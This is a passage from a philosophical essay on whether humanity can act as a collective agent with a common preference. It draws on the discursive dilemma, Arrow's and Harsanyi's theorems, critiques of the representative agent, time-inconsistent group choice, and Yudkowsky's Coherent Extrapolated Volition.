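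A crowd can do things that none of its members could do alone and still not be an agent. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, gives the example of a spontaneous mob, with all sorts of motives, that storms the Capitol, which no single member could do. On the account that Collins adopts from the philosopher Carol Rovane, what makes a group an agent is its members' commitment to reaching a consistent set of beliefs and preferences as a group. The mob's members have no such commitment, so if the building had turned out to be empty, nothing about the mob would have determined what it did next.

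### Why a group must be able to overrule its members

A group can try to form its views by majority vote. Suppose Ann, Bill and Carla sit on a village flood committee. They agree that the village should raise the river bank if and only if a flood is likely and the village can prevent it at a bearable cost. They vote on each question separately.

| | The harm is likely | We can prevent it at bearable cost | We should act |
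|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. The committee has concluded that a flood is likely, that the village can afford to prevent it, and that the village shouldn't do so. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a paradox that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in courts with several judges. The dilemma concerns judgements about what is true and what follows from it, whereas the better-known voting cycles concern preferences.

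The problem also arises in large groups. Imagine a population in which 60% accept each of two premises, and people's views on the two are independent. Only 36% (0.6 × 0.6) accept both, so a majority backs each premise while 64% reject the conclusion. The same thing happens whenever support for each premise is between 50% and about 71%. The problem gets worse as an argument gets longer. If a long-range plan depends on ten claims, each with 90% support, only about 35% of people accept all ten on the same assumption. Real opinions tend to be correlated, which makes the conflict rarer than these figures imply, but a group that means to act over a long period will probably run into it eventually.

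To be consistent, the flood committee must go against a majority of its members on at least one question. It can deny that a flood is likely, deny that prevention is affordable, or raise the bank although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Pettit suggests a straw-vote procedure in which the members vote on each question, checking each result against their earlier votes. When they find a clash, they identify the smallest set of votes that produces it and discuss which one to give up. If nobody will give way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve. A separate committee could do the checking or dictate the correction. But List and Pettit proved that, under fairly modest conditions, no rule can guarantee consistency if it decides the group's view on each question only from the members' views on that question.

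This is why a group agent's beliefs don't reduce to a tally of its members' beliefs. A committee that decides to raise the bank holds a view that most of its members reject, which is possible because its procedure allows it to overrule them.

Members can also game the procedure. Suppose the committee lets the votes on the two premises decide the matter. Bill doesn't want to raise the bank, so he has a reason to vote that a flood is unlikely even though he believes the opposite. His vote and Carla's are enough to block the work. The committee's official view is then consistent, but two of its three members privately think it is false. Bill's motives would have been a better guide to the outcome than the committee's past beliefs. So even for a real group agent, some things are better predicted by describing the individual members than by describing the group.

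Humanity has no procedure of this kind. Most UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind states on matters of peace and security, but any of its five permanent members can block a decision. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, for example, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C. They also endorse scientific reports on what that would take, but each sets its own pledge, and the pledges together fall short. Governments jointly review the shortfall every five years, which corresponds to Pettit's check for consistency. But nobody can revise a country's pledge on its behalf, so the inconsistency remains after the review.

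### Sandberg's case for collective agency

Sandberg makes a more hopeful case. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive, long-range structure with "a high degree of coordination across time and space" that changes its environment in an organised way, for systematic reasons that persist over long periods. A civilisation can continue through changes to its institutions as long as enough coherence survives. The Meiji Restoration, for example, transformed Japanese society but arguably continued the same civilisation.

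This definition makes coordination a condition of being a civilisation. Anyone who argues from it that humanity can coordinate is therefore assuming the conclusion, which is one of the collective-agent model's five assumptions. Sandberg grants that one can dispute whether humanity coordinates enough now, and says that a human civilisation may come into existence in the future even if there isn't one yet.

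Sandberg argues that institutions perform some of the functions of a mind. A crew can navigate a naval vessel when no single sailor could, and civilisations can similarly remember and process information that no individual could. His main example is environmental protection. Individual scientists noticed certain risks, activists and intellectuals brought them into public debate, and national and international organisations deliberated and responded with laws, treaties and projects. The resulting institutions then guided later action. Sandberg borrows from the philosopher Miranda Fricker the idea that a group can act *as if* it had mental faculties because its members pool their own, without there being a separate group mind.

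This history of environmental protection fits the model of civilisation as an agent, because the forecasts, deliberation and action influence one another. But it follows only the people who wanted protection. Their opponents used many of the same institutions to delay it, often successfully. A history that included both sides would look more like a long contest that one side partly won than a single agent making a decision.

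Sandberg also argues that civilisations have had different characters. The Vikings expanded opportunistically, wintering in a place and then settling there. Greek cities planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by integrating and governing new territory. He attributes such differences to how patient or risk-averse a civilisation is, and to how it combines individual contributions into collective action. If he is right, today's global civilisation presumably has a character too, and could have had a different one. Sandberg thinks there is now probably only one civilisation, which would make its character harder to identify because there is no other to compare it with.

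Some writers object that humanity can't be an agent because history follows laws that nobody chooses. The Victorian author Winwood Reade called the individual a free agent and the species "the offspring of necessity". Sandberg explains the idea through scale separation. Gas molecules collide in complicated ways, but a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of them, because the details average out. If societies are like gases, individual choices average out too, and people don't decide where history goes, either alone or together.

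Sandberg answers with an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. The course of history depends partly on new ideas, and nobody can predict an idea in full without already having it, so nobody can predict the course of history. Ideas also spread, so a small event can grow instead of averaging out, much as the slip of a single grain of rock can start an earthquake. Human affairs are even less predictable than earthquakes because people's ideas create lasting institutions that change how later events unfold. Sandberg's example is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. The result depended on who attended and on a fair amount of chance.

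Popper's argument is a good answer to strict historical laws, but Sandberg can't infer agency from it. Earthquakes also lack scale separation, and the Earth's crust isn't an agent. If the outcome of Bretton Woods depended on who happened to attend, then a few hundred delegates could redirect the world economy, but it doesn't follow that humanity redirected it.

Sandberg also considers the opposite worry, that if any small event can change everything, history may be too haphazard for civilisation to act for reasons. He replies that people build institutions partly to reduce uncertainty, and he points to the Catholic Church of the medieval and early modern periods as one that could coordinate action on a civilisational scale. The Church had a pope, councils and a body of law, so it plainly had a voice in Pettit's sense. It is good evidence that a very large group agent can exist within a civilisation,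 but Europe also contained kings, guilds and rival cities, which often ignored the pope.

Sandberg calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable". An autonomous agent controls what it does through rational reflection. Humanity has institutions that reflect, but they don't control enough of what people collectively do, because the states of the world form a "semi-anarchic" system with no authority above them. He lists some partial exceptions, including the International Court of Justice, the Montreal Protocol and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He believes that humanity's autonomy has grown tremendously over the past few centuries and could keep growing, perhaps with artificial intelligence helping with coordination.

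He also does not think autonomy would require a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top, since a person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses. But this comparison makes humanity seem a little more unified than it is. A person torn between staying and leaving eventually does one or the other, while two states can carry out opposite policies at the same time.

### Civilisational virtues

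Sandberg's interest in agency comes from a question about virtue that Toby Ord raised in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord suggested looking at humanity as a group agent "comprising all of us over all time" and asking which strengths and weaknesses of character help or hinder its flourishing. He called these civilisational virtues and vices, and left open whether they matter morally in themselves or are only useful for diagnosing what is going wrong.

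Sandberg defines a civilisational virtue as an acquired trait of a civilisation that produces good outcomes or is good in itself. He begins with epistemic virtues such as honesty, creativity and humility about error. Science is his best example, because its routines can weed out mistakes even when individual researchers are biased. He adds caution, which means avoiding extreme risks, and bravery, which means managing risk in a well-adjusted way. A patient civilisation resists using up resources too early and starts projects that will bring benefits only in the remote future, even though this may leave people alive today worse off. Peace counts as a virtue only if people settle conflicts without violence for good reasons, so a world kept at peace by the threat of mutual nuclear destruction wouldn't qualify. He also proposes care for the environment and stewardship of technology.

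Some virtues of individuals don't carry over to a civilisation. It probably has no sense of pleasure or pain, so it can't be temperate, and it could be friendly or witty only if there were other civilisations to interact with.

Whether humanity can now have any of these virtues depends on what a group virtue requires. As Sandberg presents the philosopher Donald Beggs's account, stable good behaviour is enough, and even a market could be virtuous if it reliably produced prosperity. Fricker also requires the members to commit, as members, to a good end because it is good, and to achieve it reliably. Beggs's standard is easy to meet, but meeting it doesn't show that a group is an agent. Humanity hasn't made the joint commitment that Fricker's standard would require. Sandberg says that civilisational virtues need collective deliberation and practical wisdom. Calling humanity impatient may therefore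 be a helpful diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that humanity is an agent.

### Ord's concession

In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, a World Economic Forum article, Ord concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he writes that "this is true of all collective agents", and it doesn't stop anyone from talking about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

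Disagreement alone does not stop a group from being an agent. A firm's directors may disagree, but once they have voted, the firm has a position that its staff act on and its customers can hold it to. Humanity has no comparable way to settle disagreements. It is more like a country whose government has collapsed. Such a country still has a population, common problems and perhaps a common culture, but its neighbours no longer know who can speak for it.

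Ord's description of humanity makes the problem harder because it includes the hundred billion people who have died and the generations yet to be born, none of whom can vote or go along with a decision. A firm can outlast its entire staff, but its present members don't include people who might work there in the future.

His main purpose, though, is ethical. He wants to ask what people could accomplish if they acted together and what responsibilities they collectively bear. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he says that taking the perspective of humanity means asking how a wiser humanity would act. He also says that only new institutions can give humanity as a whole the wisdom, prudence and patience it needs, and suggests seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for representatives of future generations.

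Collins gives a reason to treat Ord's two questions differently, arguing that a group can have abilities without being an agent. On her definition, a group is able to produce an outcome if each member is able to play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure that outcome. Humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, however unlikely that is. But fifty random philosophers at a conference are not able to all hit the bull's-eye tonight, because even if they all took aim, somebody would almost certainly miss. By this test humanity probably can limit global warming, even though it hasn't tried hard enough.

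Collins argues that only something capable of making decisions can have obligations, and that humanity can't make decisions. Even if every person on Earth decided to halt climate change, she denies that humanity would have decided to, because each person has the final say only over their own decision, and because "humanity decided" explains nothing that "everyone decided" doesn't. She thinks this holds even when people's decisions depend on each other. If a driver resolves to turn left provided the car in front does, two decisions together cause the turn, but the two drivers haven't made a joint decision. So Ord can sensibly ask what humanity could accomplish, but on Collins's view his question about humanity's responsibilities is about the responsibilities of people, firms and states.

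Many readers will find her verdict on the unanimous case hard to accept, and if everyone also knew of everyone else's resolve, they might well have what Gilbert calls a joint commitment. Collins says all theorists agree that humanity is not an agent, which is slightly too strong because Sandberg keeps the possibility open, though he too puts most of his hope in humanity becoming one in the future.

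### Parts that belong to different bodies

An effective agent needs goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. For example, someone who wants a cup of tea knows where the kettle is, works out that she should go downstairs and switch it on, and has the hands and legs to do it. One person usually has all four, but they can also be divided between people. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's known wishes, the patient supplies the goals and the doctor supplies almost everything else.

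Civilisation's awareness, goals, planning and capacity to act are also spread across different people and institutions. For climate change, much of the situational awareness lies with weather agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research. A treaty sets the official goal, but voters hold many competing ones. Ministries do most of the planning, while power companies, builders, farmers and boiler owners have most of the capacity to act.

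The doctor's case shows that this separation is no obstacle if the links between the parts are strong, since the doctor has a duty to follow the patient's wishes. The links are weaker in the climate case, where the panel informs governments but doesn't prescribe policy, each ministry plans for its own country, and a power company answers to its owners. Unlike a tea drinker's hands, most of these bodies are also agents in their own right. A power company has its own goals, forecasts and plans, and may use them to resist the treaty.

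Sometimes the links hold. Ord cites the eradication of smallpox as a project too large for any one country. The member states of the World Health Organization agreed on the goal, field teams reported outbreaks, and vaccinators acted on the reports until the disease was gone. For that one purpose, humanity had all four parts, and they worked together. Humanity was much better organised than the rescuers on the beach, but the arrangement covered only one disease and gave no one the authority to decide what humanity should do next.

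### Whether talk of large agents misleads

In *Against Agents & Alienation*, Ramsahoye objects to describing large social systems as agents, such as the state as a Leviathan, destructive competition as a demon called Moloch, or civilisation as a superorganism. Ramsahoye accepts that such images help people think about things too large to picture, but warns against confusing the images with the things they describe. Ramsahoye argues that no such agents exist, and that talking as if they did makes systems that people built seem like alien powers. Saying "humanity chose to burn coal" or "humanity went to the Moon" hides who made the decision.

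The best case for group agency comes from organised groups. If a flood committee raises the river bank against the wishes of two of its three members, one can't work out the committee's position from the members' views without also knowing its procedure. Talk of the committee's decision therefore refers to something real. It needn't make the committee a power alien to its members, because, as Pettit stresses, they remain ultimately in charge.

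Collins offers a different defence for groups with no such procedure. Humanity's ability to make the Earth uninhabitable doesn't depend on any particular person. If one traveller can no longer afford to fly, someone else may gain the means to clear a forest, and the ability remains. A statement about humanity captures this better than a list of eight billion individual abilities, and that statement is true whether or not humanity is an agent.

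Ramsahoye's objection is therefore too sweeping when applied to firms and states, which have procedures for deciding, or to claims about what humanity can do. It is much stronger against claims about what humanity has decided. When people say that humanity chose coal, they can point only to the choices of many buyers, sellers and governments, not to a vote or ruling.

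## A common preference: what combining many people's values requires

Even if humanity voted on its long-run future, the collective-agent model's first assumption, a common preference, would hold only if the results formed a consistent ranking. A group can lack such a ranking even when every member has one.

Imagine three blocs of equal size and three possible futures: expansion into space (E), a small, stable Earth (S), and self-transformation (T), in which people redesign their own bodies and minds.

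| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanders | E | S | T |
| Stayers | S | T | E |
| Changers | T | E | S |

Each of these rankings is reasonable. The stayers, for example, might put space last because nobody could call the settlers back, whereas people who redesign themselves at home can still change their minds. But two of the three blocs prefer E to S, two prefer S to T, and two prefer T to E, so every future loses to another by two to one.

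If this civilisation always moved to whatever most people preferred, it would leave its small Earth for space, abandon space for self-transformation, and then undo the transformation to return to a small Earth. Two-thirds of the population would favour each step. If it held just two votes instead, whoever set their order would in effect choose the result. A vote between Earth and space, followed by a vote between the winner and transformation, would lead to transformation. Starting with transformation against Earth, and then putting the winner against space, would lead to space.

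The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. It is related to the flood committee's discursive dilemma. If voters ranked three options at random, a large electorate would produce a cycle only about 9% of the time. But cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and a civilisation has a great many possible futures to choose from.

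### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every possible procedure for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking, and set five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- *Social ordering:* it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
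- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* in ranking two options, the procedure uses only people's preferences between those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. This means that no procedure meeting the other four will work for every combination of preferences. Humanity could still have a common ranking today, since people's actual preferences might happen to fit together. But a civilisation that is supposed to pursue a goal for thousands of years needs a guarantee that its procedure will always work more than a committee that meets once does, because its members' values will pass through a great many combinations.

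The most hopeful way out is to give up unrestricted domain. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting never cycles if the number of voters is odd and everyone's preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Suppose people compared the three futures only by how much each would change human life, with S at one end, E in the middle and T at the other. Nobody would then rank E last, so the stayers would have to switch to S-E-T, and E would beat both other futures.

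Some evidence suggests that discussion moves people's preferences towards this pattern. It does so by getting them to care about the same feature of the options, but "fun" has many parts. People who compare futures by novelty, safety and friendship at once can't arrange those futures along a single line.

Weakening the requirement of a social ordering helps only a little. Allan Gibbard studied procedures that keep strict preferences consistent but allow A to tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. He found that the only such procedures that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, society prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any oligarch can block a preference, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. If all three blocs held such a veto, every pair of futures would tie, because one bloc always objects, and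 civilisation would have no direction.

Dropping the non-dictatorship condition would give humanity a single set of goals, but they would be the dictator's. Under a world ruler with clear aims, humanity could look like a very coherent agent to an outside observer, but the observer would learn almost nothing from this about what people want.

Dropping independence allows procedures such as the Borda count, in which each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to the second and one to the last. With equal blocs, all three futures tie. If the expanders are 40% of the population, the stayers 35% and the changers 25%, the majorities still form a cycle, but S wins with 210 points per hundred voters, against 205 for E and 185 for T.

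Voters can change the winner by misreporting their rankings, though. If ten of the forty expanders pretend to like S least, the totals become 205 for E, 200 for S and 195 for T, and E wins although nobody has changed their mind about E and S. If all forty do this, T wins, the future they like least. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

People can also grade futures instead of only ranking them, for example as "excellent", "acceptable" or "terrible". One can then order the futures by their median grade, and this procedure satisfies versions of all five conditions. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his framework had left this possibility out. The procedure depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by each grade. Otherwise the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a result similar to Arrow's applies. Eight billion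 people who speak thousands of languages may not share a standard for "acceptable", especially for futures nobody has seen.

Arrow thought that only someone set on denying people whatever they want could object to weak Pareto. There is a better reason to object, but it applies only when people are uncertain about what will happen.

### Harsanyi's best case for the model

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi brought this information back in by using people's choices between gambles. Suppose the expanders score E at 10 and T at 0. If they would be equally happy with S for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of E and a 20% chance of T, S scores 8.

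Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by their expected score, or expected utility, and that society does so too. He added one link between them, which is that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. From these assumptions he proved that society's utility for any outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

*U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)*

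This is the best possible result for the collective-agent model. A consequentialist agent needs a function that scores predicted outcomes, and this result provides one built from everybody's preferences. The resulting ranking can't cycle, because the function gives each future a number. The function also takes full account of what people care about without requiring them to agree.

For an illustration, take these scores for the three blocs:

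| | E | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanders | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Stayers | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Changers | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total with equal weights | 14 | 18 | 13 |
| Total with double weight for changers | 18 | 18 | 23 |

If everyone's scores have equal weight, the cycle disappears and S comes first, but if the changers' scores count double, T comes first. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and they can't be worked out from people's choices between gambles, because those choices don't show whether ten points for a changer matter as much as ten points for a stayer. Dietrich (2021) adds in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a score derived from gambles may not measure how well someone's life goes, so it is debatable whether the sum represents total well-being.

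Harsanyi also assumed that society ranks gambles as a rational agent would, and worked out what its preferences must then look like. His theorem therefore doesn't show that society ranks gambles this way, which is the point in dispute for the collective-agent model.

Harsanyi's third, less obvious assumption is that people agree on how likely everything is, even if they want different things. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that his framework requires this because everyone in it faces the same gambles. "Everyone wants peace and prosperity," they remark, but people hold very different views about how to get there.

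### Agreement for opposite reasons

Two people are considering a project whose result depends on which of two states the world is in. In one state, the first person gains 10 and the second loses 12. In the other, their results are swapped. Each assigns a probability of 0.8 to the state that favours them, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. Both therefore want to go ahead, even though their combined result is −2 in either state.

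People sometimes agree on what to do only because their disagreements about facts and about values cancel out. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others want it because they treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Everyone votes for the bridge, but once it opens, one group will find that it voted for something it didn't want. Mongin argues that an outside body shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, because the two groups support it for opposite reasons.

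Harsanyi's result does not hold when people's beliefs differ. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their beliefs from members' beliefs and their values from members' values, and then maximise expected utility. They required the group to accept any probability that all members accept, and never to choose an option if everyone prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of one member. Mongin reached a similar conclusion in a more general setting.

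If the group gives both people's gains and losses equal weight, the project's expected value is −2 whatever probabilities the group adopts, so the group must reject it. But both members want the project, so weak Pareto requires the group to approve it.

Respecting unanimity only when people also agree on the probabilities can still go wrong. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and very few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both draw white. Each reasons that their own white ball is probably the only one drawn, and so tells an observer that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. But someone would say this only after drawing a white ball, so the observer can work out that there were two, an even number. Both people reasoned correctly from what they knew and reached the same wrong conclusion. A group judgement based on their pooled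 knowledge would therefore have to contradict the judgement they share.

Gilboa and colleagues propose a more limited condition, which applies only when everyone agrees on how likely each option's outcomes are. They prove that under this condition, society's values are a weighted sum of its members' values, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Their example is a duel that two gentlemen both want because each is at least 85% sure of winning. Because the two disagree about the odds, the condition doesn't apply, and society can decline to endorse the duel.

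Dietrich found a remaining flaw in how such a group learns. In his version of the duel, the two men learn that one of them lacks the superior weapon he might have had. By the group's earlier beliefs, this news should have made a duel slightly worthwhile, with an expected value of about +0.08. But when both men update their beliefs and the group averages the results, the value is −0.19, so the group can't keep to its own plans. Dietrich shows that the mismatch disappears if the group multiplies its members' probabilities together, with suitable weights, and rescales the results, instead of averaging them. He concludes that a group can be a fully rational agent.

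This rescues the idea of a collective agent but makes humanity look less like one. The rational group turns down the duel and the losing project, whereas real people who all want to go ahead generally do, since nobody objects. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. A race to settle another planet could begin the same way, with each of several powers expecting to arrive first and write the rules. An observer who saw everyone joining in might well conclude that humanity wanted the race.

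### The representative agent

Economists have long treated whole populations as one person. In many of their models, a single "representative agent" stands in for millions of consumers, and its choices are supposed to match their total purchases. This practice resembles the as-if reading of the collective-agent model. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, concluded that the representative agent deserved "a decent burial".

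His first objection is that a crowd of rational people need not behave like one rational person. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel showed that almost none of the regularities in an individual's demand for goods survive when one adds up many people's demand. For example, a population may choose *x* when it could have had *y*, and later choose *y* when it could have had *x*, which a textbook consumer with settled tastes never does. Economists can rule this out by assuming, say, that everyone has the same tastes and spends each extra pound in the same proportions, but few of them would call that realistic.

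A representative who fits people's current behaviour may still fail to predict their future behaviour. Kirman cites a study of rules that limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. Such rules affect only some investors, so when the rules change, a different representative is needed to match the market. Someone who used the original representative to forecast the effects of the change would have got them wrong.

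The most striking objection is that the representative can match total purchases perfectly, both before and after some change, and still prefer the old situation when every person it represents prefers the new one. Michael Jerison produced the first numerical example in 1984, with two consumers who received fixed shares of total income. This is possible because economists infer the representative's tastes from total purchases, which don't show who got what.

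Even if a utility function fitted the whole of human history, it might not express what people wanted, because civilisation could count as preferring a path that everyone on it would gladly have left.

Kirman also warned that a single person who behaves like a whole economy may need very peculiar preferences. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated an economy of different households, all of which had stable tastes and valued each extra unit less than the last. They then tried to explain the economy's employment, consumption and wages as the choices of one household. That household needed either tastes that kept shifting or a utility function in which extra units did not lose value in the usual way. Data from the United States often give the same result.

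*The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) shows that, for most of the forms of utility function that economists use, the average of many people's utilities has the same form as the individual utilities only if everyone is alike.

Attitudes to risk are an example. Suppose two people share a reward, and each has a degree of caution that doesn't depend on the reward's size, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. If their utilities are averaged with equal weight, the pair's caution is 0.5 when the reward is 1 but only about 0.24 when it is 100. The pair becomes less cautious as the reward grows, although neither person does. Humanity's everyday decisions could therefore be a badly misleading guide to how an average of the same people's preferences would treat a decision about the whole future.

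### Plans that a group doesn't keep

A civilisation that pursues long-term goals needs preferences that stay stable long enough for it to achieve them. Differences in patience make this hard. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives one period later. Suppose two people have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and their views count equally. They can have 10 units now or 13 units next period. The 10 units are worth 10 to both people. The 13 units are worth 6.5 to the impatient person and 11.7 to the patient one, an average of 9.1, so their combined preference is to take the 10 units now.

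When the same choice is ten periods away, the average value of the 10 units is about 1.75, and that of the 13 units, which come one period later, is about 2.04. Together they plan to wait for the 13. But when the tenth period arrives, they face the original choice again and take the 10.

The impatient person always prefers the 10 and the patient person always prefers the 13. Their average shifts because the impatient person hardly cares about anything ten periods away, so the patient person's view dominates distant plans. A group like this will plan to be far-sighted later, but prefer the 10 once the choice is immediate.

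If discount factors in a large population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit *t* periods away is 1/(1 + *t*). Postponing a benefit from now until the next period halves its value, while postponing it from period 100 to period 101 reduces its value by about 1%.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the problem extends beyond averaging. If people's discount factors differ at all, any well-behaved way of combining their utilities will be inconsistent over time, unless it ignores unanimous wishes or follows one person alone. Voting doesn't help, because it produces cycles when the set of options is reasonably rich. Jackson and Yariv also asked volunteers to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the volunteers were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

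Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv also assume that the group judges the future by the same standard at every date. If each person's weight can change over time, the group can keep its plans. The impatient person's weight must be multiplied by 0.5 each period and the patient person's by 0.9. After ten periods the patient person would have about 357 times as much weight, and the pair would wait for the 13 as planned. Millner and Heal also object to this kind of experiment because the volunteers made one-off choices and never had to revisit a plan.

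Shifting the weights can be fair. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who ignored the past would give Ada some of Bertha's savings, since only the twins' ages have changed. Most people would say this is unfair to Bertha because Ada has already spent her own share.

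The defence works for the twins because the same two people are there throughout. Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. In each generation, some citizens care a good deal about their descendants and some don't. Each generation decides how much to extract by weighing the views of the people then alive, and its impatient members have no reason to accept less weight just because their great-grandparents were also impatient. Millner and Heal think constant weights are the more realistic assumption here, and they bring the reversals back. Humanity's long-run future is much more like the oil example than the twins' inheritance, because the people making the decisions change from one generation to the next.

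In the oil example, the mix of opinions stays the same from one generation to the next, but real values change. Suppose the expanders, stayers and changers are successive generations rather than contemporaries. The expanders build a fleet, the stayers ground it, and the changers turn the shipyards into clinics. Each generation has a consistent ranking and may act on it skilfully, but the fleet still goes to waste. Unless later values converge, a civilisation can act purposefully in every century without pursuing any one goal for a thousand years.

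### Bargains and partial agreement

A defender of the model can point out that the three blocs don't need a common ranking if they can make a deal. The universe is large, so the expanders could have the stars, the stayers could keep the Earth, and the changers could settle somewhere in between and do as they liked. If each bloc cared only about how its own people lived, everyone would get their first choice. On the scores used earlier, that totals 30 points, against 18 for the best single future.

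The deal works less well if people care about the universe as a whole. Stayers who think it wrong to fill the galaxy with people won't be content with a quiet Earth. A bargain also reflects the parties' strength when they made it, so a bloc that grows more powerful has a reason to reopen it. Jackson and Yariv's theorem applies to bargained outcomes too, as long as a single utility function can represent the resulting choices. Parties may also agree to a bargain because each expects to come out ahead, as in the duel. A peace treaty can shape events for a long time even though its signatories still want different things.

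Another reply is that a common preference needn't rank everything. It could be a partial ordering, which places one future above another only when everyone agrees. Such an ordering wouldn't rank E, S and T against each other, but it would put all three above a burnt-out planet. Civilisation would then have a direction in the limited sense that its members agree on which outcomes to avoid.

Partial orderings need careful handling. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, examines a principle that many well-known authors have used: if one option is better for someone and *not worse* for anyone else, it is better overall. This sounds harmless, but it fails when people find some options impossible to rank. Suppose two people can't rank a life of exploration against a settled life, and a slightly better version of either doesn't help them decide. They are comparing four futures:

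| Future | First person's life | Second person's life |
|---|---|---|
| A | Better exploration | Settled |
| B | Exploration | Better exploration |
| C | Better settled | Exploration |
| D | Settled | Better settled |

A is better than B for the first person and not worse for the second, who can't rank their life in A against their life in B. In the same way, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, so the cycle returns even without voting. Hedden concludes that the principle is false, and that the safe version requires an option to be *at least as good* for everyone else. That version does not rank these four futures, so a partial ordering that stays consistent may rank very little.

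How much a common preference can rank depends on how much people agree about. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy and safe and wants their children to live, so a common preference does exist for ends like these, in the sense that hardly anyone opposes them. This is the strongest reply to doubts about a common preference, and it probably explains why child survival came closest to passing the tests for steering.

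But people who agree on ends can still disagree about how much of one to give up for another. Two people who both value health and freedom, for example, can disagree completely about a quarantine. The expanders, stayers and changers could all promise long and healthy lives, so a shared wish for health wouldn't help humanity choose between them. Shared ends rule out many terrible futures. "More fun" was supposed to pick out a direction among the remaining ones, which shared ends alone don't do.

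### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps people disagree mainly because they are ignorant or haven't thought for long enough. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for a future superintelligent AI based on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we want to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where people's wishes under those conditions agreed.

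Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Harder cases need more extrapolation. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and their extrapolated wishes "distance", and it is large when they would need years of education to recognise the wishes as their own. "Spread" measures how unpredictable the extrapolation is. "Muddle" measures how far the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.

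Combining the results would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a faint and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to prevent things than to bring them about, so ruling out a narrow set of terrible futures would take less consensus than steering towards a narrow set of good ones. This fits what people already agree on, and it suggests that even an idealised humanity might be firmer about what it wants to avoid than about what it plans to do.

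Extrapolation removes spurious unanimity. If the two people with the project knew which state the world was in, one of them would foresee a loss of 12 and refuse. But an open conflict of interest would then replace their agreement, so more knowledge can divide people as well as unite them. Yudkowsky allows for this, and says that if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely rather than rely on a guess.

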